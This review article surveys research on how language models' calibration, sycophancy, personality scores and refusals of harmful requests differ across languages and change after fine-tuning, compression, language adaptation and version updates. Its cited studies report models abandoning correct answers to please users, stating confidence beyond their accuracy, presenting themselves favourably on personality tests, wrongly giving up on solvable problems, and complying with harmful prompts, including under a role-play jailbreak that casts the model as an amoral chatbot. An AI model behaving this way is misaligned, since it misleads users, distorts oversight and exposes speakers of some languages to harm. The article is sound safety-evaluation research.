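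With the second prompt, models built to be multilingual, such as Gemma and Qwen, recognized unsolvable problems about equally well in all three languages, but they wrongly gave up on solvable problems more often in French than in English, and most often in Greek. Of two models that developers had adapted to one language, French-Alpaca-8B gave up most often in French and Llama-Krikri-8B in Greek, and for both, many of the extra cases were solvable problems. It seems that further training in a language can make a model give up more readily in that language without making it better at judging when to. The evidence is indirect, because these results compare different languages and models, not one model before and after adaptation.

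Models can also give wrong answers about which languages they support. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that models claimed to support languages they couldn't reliably identify in text, and that small changes to the prompt changed which languages they claimed. A speaker of a small language therefore can't find out how far to trust a model by asking it. The study compares only languages and models.

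### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers usually take confidence from the probability that the model assigns to its answer, not from phrases such as "I'm sure". To compute the expected calibration error, they sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the difference between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

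$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. A model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 57% of the time has an error of 23%.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured calibration in eight model families and over 100 languages. Llama 3 had an average calibration error of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. The models' late-middle layers gave a better estimate of whether an answer was right than the final layer did, and the researchers attribute this to training centered on English. If so, the models contain some of the information they need to express uncertainty accurately, but it doesn't reach the output. The study compares languages but not model versions.

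*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on example answers in high-resource languages, using two benchmarks that cover 29 and 42 languages. Confidence rose significantly even in low-resource languages, where accuracy improved marginally or not at all. If training raised a model's accuracy in a language from 50% to 51% and its confidence from 55% to 75%, for example, the gap between them would grow from 5 points to 24, even though the model had become slightly more accurate.

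This is the most direct evidence on whether any part of honesty transfers, and it shows confidence transferring without the knowledge to justify it. An accuracy test in the affected languages would show no harm. The researchers found that label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than fully certain of each example answer, kept the model better calibrated in all the languages without any training data in the low-resource ones.

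### Bending to the user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A model that gives up an answer under pressure may be deferring to the user, or it may never have had the correct answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) separates these cases by asking each question first without pressure, then with one of four kinds of objection, such as a claim that most people disagree. The table shows how often three models abandoned an initially correct answer on 100 TruthfulQA questions per language.

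| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
| - | - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.3% | 45.7% | 46.5% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.3% | 30.0% | 45.9% | 39.3% | 21.8% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.6% | 18.8% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 20.5% | 23.0% |

Qwen answered best in English but also gave in most often there. Post-training may have rewarded agreement mainly in English, and the habit may have transferred only partly to Japanese. If so, poor transfer would have protected Japanese speakers. The experiment can't confirm this because it compares languages, not stages of training.

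Pokharel and Agrawal also report an overall sycophancy rate that includes answers that were wrong to begin with. This rate is harder to interpret because a model that changes a wrong answer after an objection may be behaving sensibly.

The pattern looks different in smaller languages. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that endorsed the user's view and one that disagreed or refused, then checked which reply the model assigned a higher average probability per token. All six models favored the agreeing reply more often in five languages nearly absent from post-training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model specialized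 in Indian languages.

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M had almost no gap between high-resource languages and a middle group that includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Shah and colleagues credit training aimed at those languages and conclude that coverage matters more than model size.

Their method avoids counting bad grammar as bad behavior, but it doesn't separate sycophancy from weak language skills as fully as they claim. A model with weak Lao still has to favor one of the two replies, and might favor the one with more familiar words. This may partly explain why Qwen 2.5 7B looks more sycophantic in the least-resourced languages here, yet gave way most in English when Pokharel and Agrawal tested it. The two studies also measure different things, as this one tests whether a model prefers a ready-made agreeing reply, while Pokharel and Agrawal test whether it abandons a correct answer.

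*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku were much less sycophantic overall than earlier generations, though the degree varied across six languages. None of these three studies trained a model to be more or less sycophantic in one language and then tested it in another.

### Training a trait in one language

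Direct experiments on character are also hard to find, if any exist. Such an experiment would train a model to be warmer, blunter or more cautious in English and then have people rate its replies in Basque. Toxicity is partly a matter of manner, so the closest result is probably Li, Yong and Bach's finding that preference training in English made models less toxic in many other languages.

In emergent misalignment, a model that learns bad behavior from narrow fine-tuning, such as harmful advice on one subject, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies this spread by fine-tuning three open models on 24 training sets, one for each combination of three subject areas, four kinds of task, and good or bad answers. The sets do not vary by language, but a researcher could replace the subject areas with languages and measure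 whether bad behavior learned in English appears in Welsh, and whether retraining in English then removes it from both.

There is some reason to expect a trait trained in one language to carry over to others. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that skills learned in fine-tuning transfer better between languages that a model represents similarly. Training that made the middle layers' representations of different languages more similar improved transfer, including to languages left out of that training. But these experiments tested tasks, and character traits may depend more on the details of a language, such as its forms of address.

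### Personality questionnaires

Much of the work on how character varies by language uses questionnaires written for people, most of which measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* gave a 60-question Big Five test to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese. According to *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCW Plus, the researchers also tested Le Chat in French and repeated every test 30 times. The models' scores depended on the language of the test.

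The repetitions make it unlikely that random variation explains the differences. They don't rule out a translation effect, because a Chinese item may be slightly easier to agree with than its English counterpart in every repetition. The study compares only languages, and none of the three is small.

It's also uncertain what the scores imply about how a model behaves. Models tend to answer personality tests in ways that make them look good. In *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, Salecha compares the size of the effect to an average person suddenly pretending to have a more desirable personality than 85% of the population. The likely cause is the stage of post-training in which people choose the answers they prefer. An update that changed this tendency in one language could shift the scores in that language without changing how the model treats anyone.

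Conversely, the scores may stay the same when a model changes. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average agreeableness scores of 4.24 for GPT-3.5 and 4.27 for both GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a five-point scale. The comparison is between models, not languages. A questionnaire that barely distinguishes GPT-3.5 from GPT-5 on agreeableness could easily miss a smaller change after an update.

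Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, question whether inventories validated on people apply to language models. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), who follow trait scores through the stages of training, criticize earlier research for relying on self-reports and doing little to check behavior. However, researchers from Cambridge and Google DeepMind tested 18 models and found that the scores of larger, post-trained models were reliable and predicted some behavior, according to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge). Smaller and base models answered inconsistently. A model that is weak in Basque might also answer inconsistently when tested in Basque, even if its English scores are reliable.

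Ratings of actual replies avoid most of these problems. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* compares English and Turkish answers to dental patients by Claude and GPT-4o. The Turkish answers scored lower on all six qualities rated. The difference was largest for empathy, at 0.69 points, compared with 0.44 for accuracy and 0.12 for safety. Overall, it was larger for GPT-4o than for Claude. A developer who checked only the safety of the Turkish answers would have missed most of the difference in quality. But the study covers one medical specialty and compares languages, not versions of the same model.

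## How later updates weaken refusals in some languages

An update can weaken refusals even if the developer only wanted to make the model better at some task, cheaper to run or more fluent in a new language. As in the experiments that add refusals, researchers made the new versions themselves. They applied each of these changes to finished open models and measured refusals in several languages before and after.

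### Harmless fine-tuning

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained models on data unrelated to safety. They used a language model to generate 1,000 English prompts and answers, checked by hand that none touched on harmful subjects, and machine-translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on one language at a time.

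They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap and popular method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a grid of weights $W$, the new weights are

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. If $W$ is 2,000 by 2,000 and $r$ is 16, LoRA trains 64,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The factor $\alpha/r$ sets how strongly the correction counts, and Hawkins and colleagues mostly set it to 8.

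They tested refusals with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful English prompts on 44 topics. They translated it into the other eight languages, and native speakers rewrote any prompt whose meaning had changed. They tested each model in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on.

Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B on the English examples barely changed its behavior in English. Fine-tuning it in other languages generally made it comply with fewer harmful prompts in English but many more in the language used for fine-tuning. The version fine-tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as the original model. A developer who tested that version only in English would probably have thought the update harmless.

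Hawkins and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest model in each family at a gentler setting, with $\alpha/r$ at 2. The table shows unsafe response rates before and after this fine-tuning. The last two columns give the uneven shift in percentage points, calculated from the paper's figures for both settings.

| Model and fine-tuning language | English prompts | Prompts in that language | Uneven shift, gentler | Uneven shift, stronger |
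| - | - | - | - | - |
| Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese | 30.2% → 36.8% | 17.7% → 42.5% | +18.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Hindi | 30.2% → 44.8% | 16.6% → 43.3% | +12.1 | −21.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Portuguese | 34.5% → 42.1% | 13.2% → 25.9% | +5.1 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | 34.5% → 43.0% | 23.0% → 25.3% | −6.2 | −25.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2% → 68.6% | 65.7% → 47.9% | −3.2 | −12.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% → 46.0% | 42.3% → 12.6% | +7.5 | +9.2 |

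Gemma 3 1B became less safe in every case, but the effect of the gentler setting would have been harder to notice from English tests. That setting raised the unsafe response rate by 25 points in Portuguese and only 7 in English. The stronger setting raised both by more than 40 points. Qwen3 0.6B looks safer after fine-tuning, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so the fine-tuning may have damaged the model rather than made it safer.

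Some of the increases may come from better fluency. The original models usually complied less often in other languages than in English, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have improved the quality of the models' answers.

After fine-tuning, the unsafe response rate of the one-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama models rose proportionally more in languages with more text online. The other four models showed no significant relationship. Irish, the only minority language in the study, was also the only language in which fine-tuning didn't sharply raise Gemma 3 1B's unsafe response rate. This is weak evidence about what a well-made update would do, because native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. The grader model also worked from English translations of the answers, and only 74% of the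 translations from Irish were accurate.

### Why knowledge scores give little warning

Hawkins and colleagues also tested every model on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a standard knowledge test. They conclude that changes in safety are largely separate from changes in general ability. In Gemma 3 1B, versions with better knowledge scores tended to comply with more harmful prompts. In Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose as knowledge scores fell. In Gemma 3 4B and the Qwen models, compliance generally fell while knowledge scores rose or stayed about the same.

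There is a relationship within some models, but its direction varies by model. A developer who blocked updates only when knowledge scores fell could have released the worst versions of Gemma 3 1B.

These comparisons use refusals in English. For the other languages, the best evidence is a test of how well each model predicts text in the language it was fine-tuned on. Only Irish fine-tuning consistently changed the results. Portuguese fine-tuning could therefore leave a model about as good at predicting Portuguese text while greatly weakening its refusals.

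The amount of change inside a model is also a poor predictor of how much its refusals will weaken. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each model's refusal direction. In five of the six models, fine-tuning in English moved it further than fine-tuning in any other language, yet the English-tuned versions often stayed closest to the original rate of compliance with harmful English prompts.

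### Compression

A developer can also change a model's refusals without any training, by compressing it. The simplest form of quantization replaces each weight $w$ with a whole number $q$:

$$q = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

$N$ is the number of bits, and the compressed model uses $q\Delta$ in place of $w$. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.70, the step $\Delta$ is 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. One large weight makes the steps coarser for all the others, so developers usually apply the formula to small groups of weights, often 128 at a time.

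*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* was the first broad study of quantization's effects across languages, though it tested the quality of answers rather than refusals. When compressed to 4 bits, a model with 103 billion parameters lost only 0.3% on automatic tests in French and 1.7% in Japanese. People who compared answers to 150 harder prompts in each language preferred the compressed model about 42% of the time in French and Japanese, 46% in English, and about 48% in Korean and Spanish. A rate of 50% would mean no difference. These ratings don't show the larger losses in non-Latin scripts that appeared in the automatic scores, but with so few prompts, differences of this size could be due to chance.

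Al Hakim and colleagues have since measured refusals with MultiJail. The table shows the percentage of safe answers before and after compression to 4 bits with GPTQ, a common method.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
| - | - | - | - |
| Gemma 7B | 92.9 → 93.4 | 50.9 → 43.9 | 57.1 → 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3 → 78.7 | 15.2 → 6.9 | 31.9 → 15.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.1 → 87.0 | 81.3 → 74.5 | 81.4 → 72.3 |

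Qwen is the clearest example of a change that English tests on the same prompts would miss. Its share of unsafe or incoherent answers rose by 9.1 percentage points in Arabic but 0.1 in English. Llama's losses are harder to interpret because GPTQ also cut its score on an English multiple-choice safety test from 76.5% to 34.7%. This suggests broader damage to the model, so some of the Arabic answers that stopped being safe may have become incoherent rather than harmful.

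Milder compression did less harm. Two 8-bit methods changed the share of safe answers by less than 4 points in every model and language. Al Hakim and colleagues also tried keeping the 60% of weights that mattered most for safety and fairness at 16 bits while compressing the rest to 4 bits with another method, AWQ. Llama then gave safe answers to 89.1% of the Arabic prompts, far more than before compression. It's odd for compression to improve a model this much, and none of their safety tests measures over-refusal, so the model may have become too ready to refuse. The method also gives up more than half of the memory savings, since the weights average 11.2 bits each.

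One possible cause of uneven losses is the sample text, usually all English, that GPTQ and AWQ use to decide which rounding errors matter most. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) replaced it with text in other languages, which usually improved text prediction across ten languages. Text in isiXhosa also helped with the related languages Sotho and Zulu. But the gains were sometimes small, and *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* found no significant benefit from non-English sample text in a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither study tested refusals.

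Changing the sample text doesn't prevent large losses at very low precision. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.6 for translation from English into Bengali before compression, 75.1 at 4 bits and 44.9 at 2 bits. Using Bengali sample text raised the 2-bit score to 48.0. The French score fell only from 77.7 to 73.8 at 2 bits. A developer checking the 4-bit translation scores would have seen little harm, yet GPTQ at 4 bits halved the same model's share of safe answers in Arabic. The languages and compression methods differ, so this only hints that compression can harm refusals more than translation.

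### Adapting a model to a new language

Speakers of a small language may benefit most from an update that teaches a model their language. But this training can also overwrite what the model learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites evidence that training on a new language can weaken safety even when all the data are harmless.

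Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, adapted OLMo 2 chat models to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo using ordinary text. Training all the weights cut English scores for chat and following instructions by about a third. When they instead froze half of the model, chosen to protect the weights that mattered most for its original training examples, the scores fell by only about 5%. They tested safety only in English, so their results don't show whether the models refused harmful requests in any of the five languages before or after the training.

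Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, did test refusals in the new languages. They fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on 70,000 to 80,000 examples of ordinary instructions and answers in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe responses to MultiJail prompts in the language used for fine-tuning. In the fourth column, the training data also included some of a set of 2,000 English safety examples. The last column shows results for layer swapping, explained below.

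| Model and language | Original | Language training | With safety examples | Layer swapping |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 37.8% | 57.9% | 37.1% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 42.8% | 50.0% | 32.7% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 55.9% | 58.5% | 42.6% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Telugu | 47.4% | 49.3% | 42.2% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, Korean | 10.7% | 44.6% | 11.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, Bengali | 32.0% | 36.8% | 34.0% | 26.3% |
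| Qwen3 8B, Swahili | 72.9% | 73.4% | 73.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, Telugu | 50.0% | 52.8% | 52.1% | 45.5% |

Language training raised every rate, but only the Korean increases are clearly too large to be due to chance. On Llama, Shin and Hwang trained the Korean version with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at least six times that of the other languages, which may explain part of the difference. On Qwen, Korean had the same learning rate as Bengali and Telugu, but its refusals still weakened a lot. Qwen originally refused far more harmful prompts in Korean than in the other three languages, so its refusal rate could also fall further in Korean.

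The measured rate of unsafe answers in Swahili depends heavily on the grader model. The table uses scores from Gemma 3 27B, which classified 55.9% of the original Llama model's Swahili answers as unsafe. A second grader, Qwen3Guard, classified 14.7% as unsafe. The two graders agreed closely on Korean. Shin and Hwang didn't report English results for the language-trained models, so their figures show regressions but not whether safety in English changed by a different amount.

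Adding English safety examples prevented almost all of the increase in Korean. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, also treat weakened refusals as a form of forgetting, and found that methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced the damage from training on math, sentiment and coding tasks. For Basque, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that training on example instructions limited forgetting and that combining English and Basque instructions usually worked best, though this result concerns answer quality, not refusals. Good safety examples are expensive and often need manual curation, according to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which makes them harder to obtain in a language with few speakers.

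### Layer swapping

Layer swapping combines two fine-tuned versions of the same model without further training. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the method, researchers fine-tuned one version on a language and another on math in English, then combined the first and last layers of the language version with the middle layers of the math version. A follow-up, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025), found that layer swapping worked best on average among several ways to combine separately trained skills.

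Shin and Hwang replaced the math version with one trained on English safety examples. They measured how much each layer had changed in the safety and language versions, relative to its original weights, rather than fixing in advance which layers to take from each. They then took each layer from the version where it accounted for a clearly larger share of the total change, and averaged layers with similar shares.

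The combined model was safer than the language-trained one in seven of the eight cases in the table and kept roughly the same general ability. The exception was Swahili on Qwen, where English safety training alone had not helped either (75.8% unsafe answers, compared with 72.9% originally). Layer swapping can only transfer refusals that the safety-trained model already has in that language.

### How a large developer's update compares

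If a large developer trains an existing model further, the update can weaken refusals in the same way, because it changes weights that refusals depend on. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) calls this loss a structural property of fine-tuning, since it can happen even when the training data is harmless. A developer who compresses the finished model to save money also takes on the second risk.

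But full post-training is much broader than these experiments. A developer can train refusals in the same round as everything else, and Shin and Hwang's Korean results suggest this would prevent much of the damage. It may help less in cases like Swahili on Qwen, where English safety examples had little effect.

The tested models are also small. When Hawkins and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, harmless fine-tuning still changed refusals more in some languages than in others. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, so the effects may differ in size there.

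Hawkins and colleagues' main experiment also leaves out the kind of update that a Basque speaker may be most likely to get, one with nearly all its new training data in English. They tested the English-tuned models only on English prompts, so the results don't show how that fine-tuning affected refusals in the other eight languages.

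## Successive model versions tested on the same prompts

Tests of successive released versions can show whether real updates affect languages unevenly. The best-known comparison used only English. Some larger studies cover many languages and happen to include successive versions, but they mostly report gaps between languages. Much of the evidence on change therefore has to be recalculated from their figures.

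### Two versions of ChatGPT

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They gave both snapshots of each model the same prompts. The published examples of these prompts are all in English. One test used 100 sensitive questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. They also tested a jailbreak, which placed each question inside a story in which the model had to play an amoral chatbot.

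| Test | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
| - | - | - |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Same questions with a jailbreak | 78% → 31% | 100% → 96% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% → 22.1% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
| Telling prime from composite numbers | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |

The two models moved in opposite directions on sensitive questions over the same three months, although GPT-3.5's rise is only six questions and could be due to chance. GPT-4's answers to these questions also shrank from an average of 652 characters to 141, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals, a change that a count of refusals would not show.

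Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the change was random. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to about 27% of the survey questions in June than in March. When they ran each snapshot twice, the answers differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. Most of the changed answers therefore came from the update.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities in pretraining, and later fine-tuning affects whether it shows them. They also pointed out that the first version of the paper they were criticizing tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so it had been equally bad at the task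 both times.

Chen and colleagues' revised paper, the source of the table's figures, uses equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls sharply. The two results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with small factors, while the revised test includes even numbers and other easily recognized composites. Whether an update looks like a regression can evidently depend on the choice of test items.

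The distinction between behavior and ability matters less for refusals, honesty and character, because these are behaviors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behavior can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. It is harder to decide whether a given change is for the worse. Zou, who co-wrote the paper, warns in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is difficult to say in general whether the models are improving or declining. GPT-4's lower answer rate on sensitive questions may reflect a general reluctance to answer rather than better safety, since the test had no harmless counterparts to those questions and the model also stopped answering most survey questions.

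### Ten languages and 1.9 million answers

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Stanford University, reports the largest multilingual test of released models. The team gave the 315 MultiJail prompts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They ran most of the models at four sampling settings, from fairly predictable to very random, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million answers.

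If a model gives many unsafe answers in Javanese, the cause could be a weak model, a difficult set of prompts, a language that all models handle badly or a few faulty translations. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam designer assumes that a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Here the student is a model, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is

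$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Bigl(\alpha_i\bigl[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\bigr]\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
| - | - |
| $\theta_j$ | How safe the model is in English |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) this particular model is in language $L$ |
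| $\beta_i$ | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | How much harder language $L$ makes every prompt, for all models |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | How much harder this particular prompt is in language $L$, for all models |
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero by definition. The method needs prompts that behave alike in every language to distinguish a language in which all prompts are harder from one in which only some are. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 most consistent prompts and constrained their $\tau$ to stay close to zero.

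For silent regressions, the most useful term is $\delta_{jL}$, which the paper calls a language-specific deficit. Suppose a developer replaces an old version with a new one. In English, safety changes by $\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}$. In language $L$ it changes by the same amount plus any change in the deficit. The terms for prompts and languages cancel because they are the same for both versions, which leaves

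$$\text{uneven shift}(L) = \delta_{\text{new},L} - \delta_{\text{old},L}$$

Higher values are safer on this scale, so a negative shift means that the model became less safe in that language relative to English. For example, suppose a prompt has $\alpha = 2.7$ (about the average) and $\beta = 0$, in a language where $\gamma + \tau = 0.3$. An old version with $\theta = 1.0$ and $\delta = -0.2$ answers safely 94% of the time in English and 79% in the other language. If an update raises $\theta$ to 1.3 but lowers $\delta$ to −0.7, the rate of safe answers rises to 97% in English and falls to 69% in the other language. The uneven shift is −0.5, and the model has regressed in the other language.

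In the real data, $\delta$ averaged −0.26 outside English. It differed by an average of 0.05 between two sampling settings of the same model, and by 0.38 between different models with nearly the same overall unsafe response rate. Two models can therefore look equally safe overall and still differ a lot in particular languages. A shift of 0.5 between versions would be much larger than the effect of the sampling setting.

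The method can also make predictions for a language it has no data on. When Zhang and colleagues left out one language at a time, the fitted model still rated a safe answer in that language as more likely to be safe than an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. But it based these predictions on the tested model's general safety and the prompt's difficulty. Estimating $\delta$ requires answers in the language itself, so a developer could not use this method to find an uneven shift in Basque without testing in Basque.

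Testing each prompt several times matters more in smaller languages. In Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, models were more likely to answer the same prompt safely on one attempt and unsafely on another. A tester who asks each version only once would see more negative flips in these languages by chance alone.

### Models that were least safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the share of unsafe answers was highest in English, contrary to what earlier studies would suggest. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all 4 of DeepSeek's and 2 of the 5 of Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's models followed the expected pattern more closely and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

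Configurations of the same model behave alike, so these 22 results aren't independent. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. The pattern also appeared on XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful prompts, where 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, including 8 from OpenAI that had not shown the pattern on MultiJail.

A model might seem safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the request. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages. These are the unsafe response rates before and after removing such answers and blocked requests:

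| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after |
| - | - | - | - |
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

English remained at least 6 percentage points less safe than the other three languages. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from configurations that were least safe in English. The models complied in detail in English but gave short refusals in the low-resource languages. This largely rules out the possibility that Grok simply failed to understand the prompts, but they didn't run the automated check on DeepSeek or Claude. A model could also pass the check by answering on topic while misunderstanding an important word.

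The direction of the language gap depends on the model. Nobody has yet explained why, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

### What the same data could show about updates

The Stanford study includes several pairs of older and newer models. The table gives their unsafe response rates across all ten languages. The ranges cover the different sampling settings and come from combining the paper's figures.

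| Older model | Rate | Newer model | Rate |
| - | - | - | - |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.5–4.3% | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 10.7–11.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.3–2.6% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0–4.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0–6.6% | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.2–5.0% |

Two of the three newer models complied with harmful prompts more often than the older ones, and the sampling setting can't explain the difference. The Gemini and Claude pairs span more than one update, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku came in between.

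The paper doesn't report how these changes varied by language, although a heat map shows each model's results in each language. The configurations that were least safe in English include two from Claude. These are probably the two settings of Haiku 4.5, rather than two of the three settings of Claude 3 Haiku, because settings of the same model tend to give similar results. If so, English became the least safe language between the two versions, and testing in English would have been a good way to detect the overall rise.

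Zhang and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could settle this without querying any model again. They could compare the old version's ten answers with the new version's ten for each prompt and language, then calculate the uneven shift and count negative flips.

A rise in the unsafe response rate may not be a regression. MultiJail is supposed to contain only harmful prompts, but GPT-5.2 judged 45 of the 315 English versions to be harmless or mostly harmless. In one, the writer asks how to stop criminals from using their credit card. The increase from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash is equivalent to 20 to 26 prompts, so fewer refusals of harmless prompts could in principle account for all of it. That would require the grader to mark helpful answers to harmless questions as unsafe, which its instructions should discourage. The study includes no separate set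 of harmless prompts, so it can't show how much of the rise is a real loss of safety.

### Three generations of Qwen

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring uneven shift. It tested vision-language models, which accept images along with text, on 100,440 harmful pairs of images and requests in ten languages. The harm is mainly in the text in about half of the pairs and mainly in the image in the rest. The study compared three generations of Alibaba's open Qwen models, averaging the results for the smaller models in each generation. The table shows unsafe response rates.

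| Harm and languages | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
| - | - | - | - |
| In the text: English and Chinese | 67.8% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| In the text: eight other languages | 70.3% | 56.6% | 35.7% |
| Gap, in points | 2.5 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| In the image: English and Chinese | 43.6% | 37.8% | 26.4% |
| In the image: eight other languages | 35.9% | 37.4% | 29.8% |
| Gap, in points | −7.7 | −0.4 | 3.5 |

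When the harm was in the text, each new generation was safer in both groups of languages, but English and Chinese together improved by 4.5 points more than the other languages in the first update and 4.9 points more in the second. The smaller improvement for speakers of the other languages isn't a regression.

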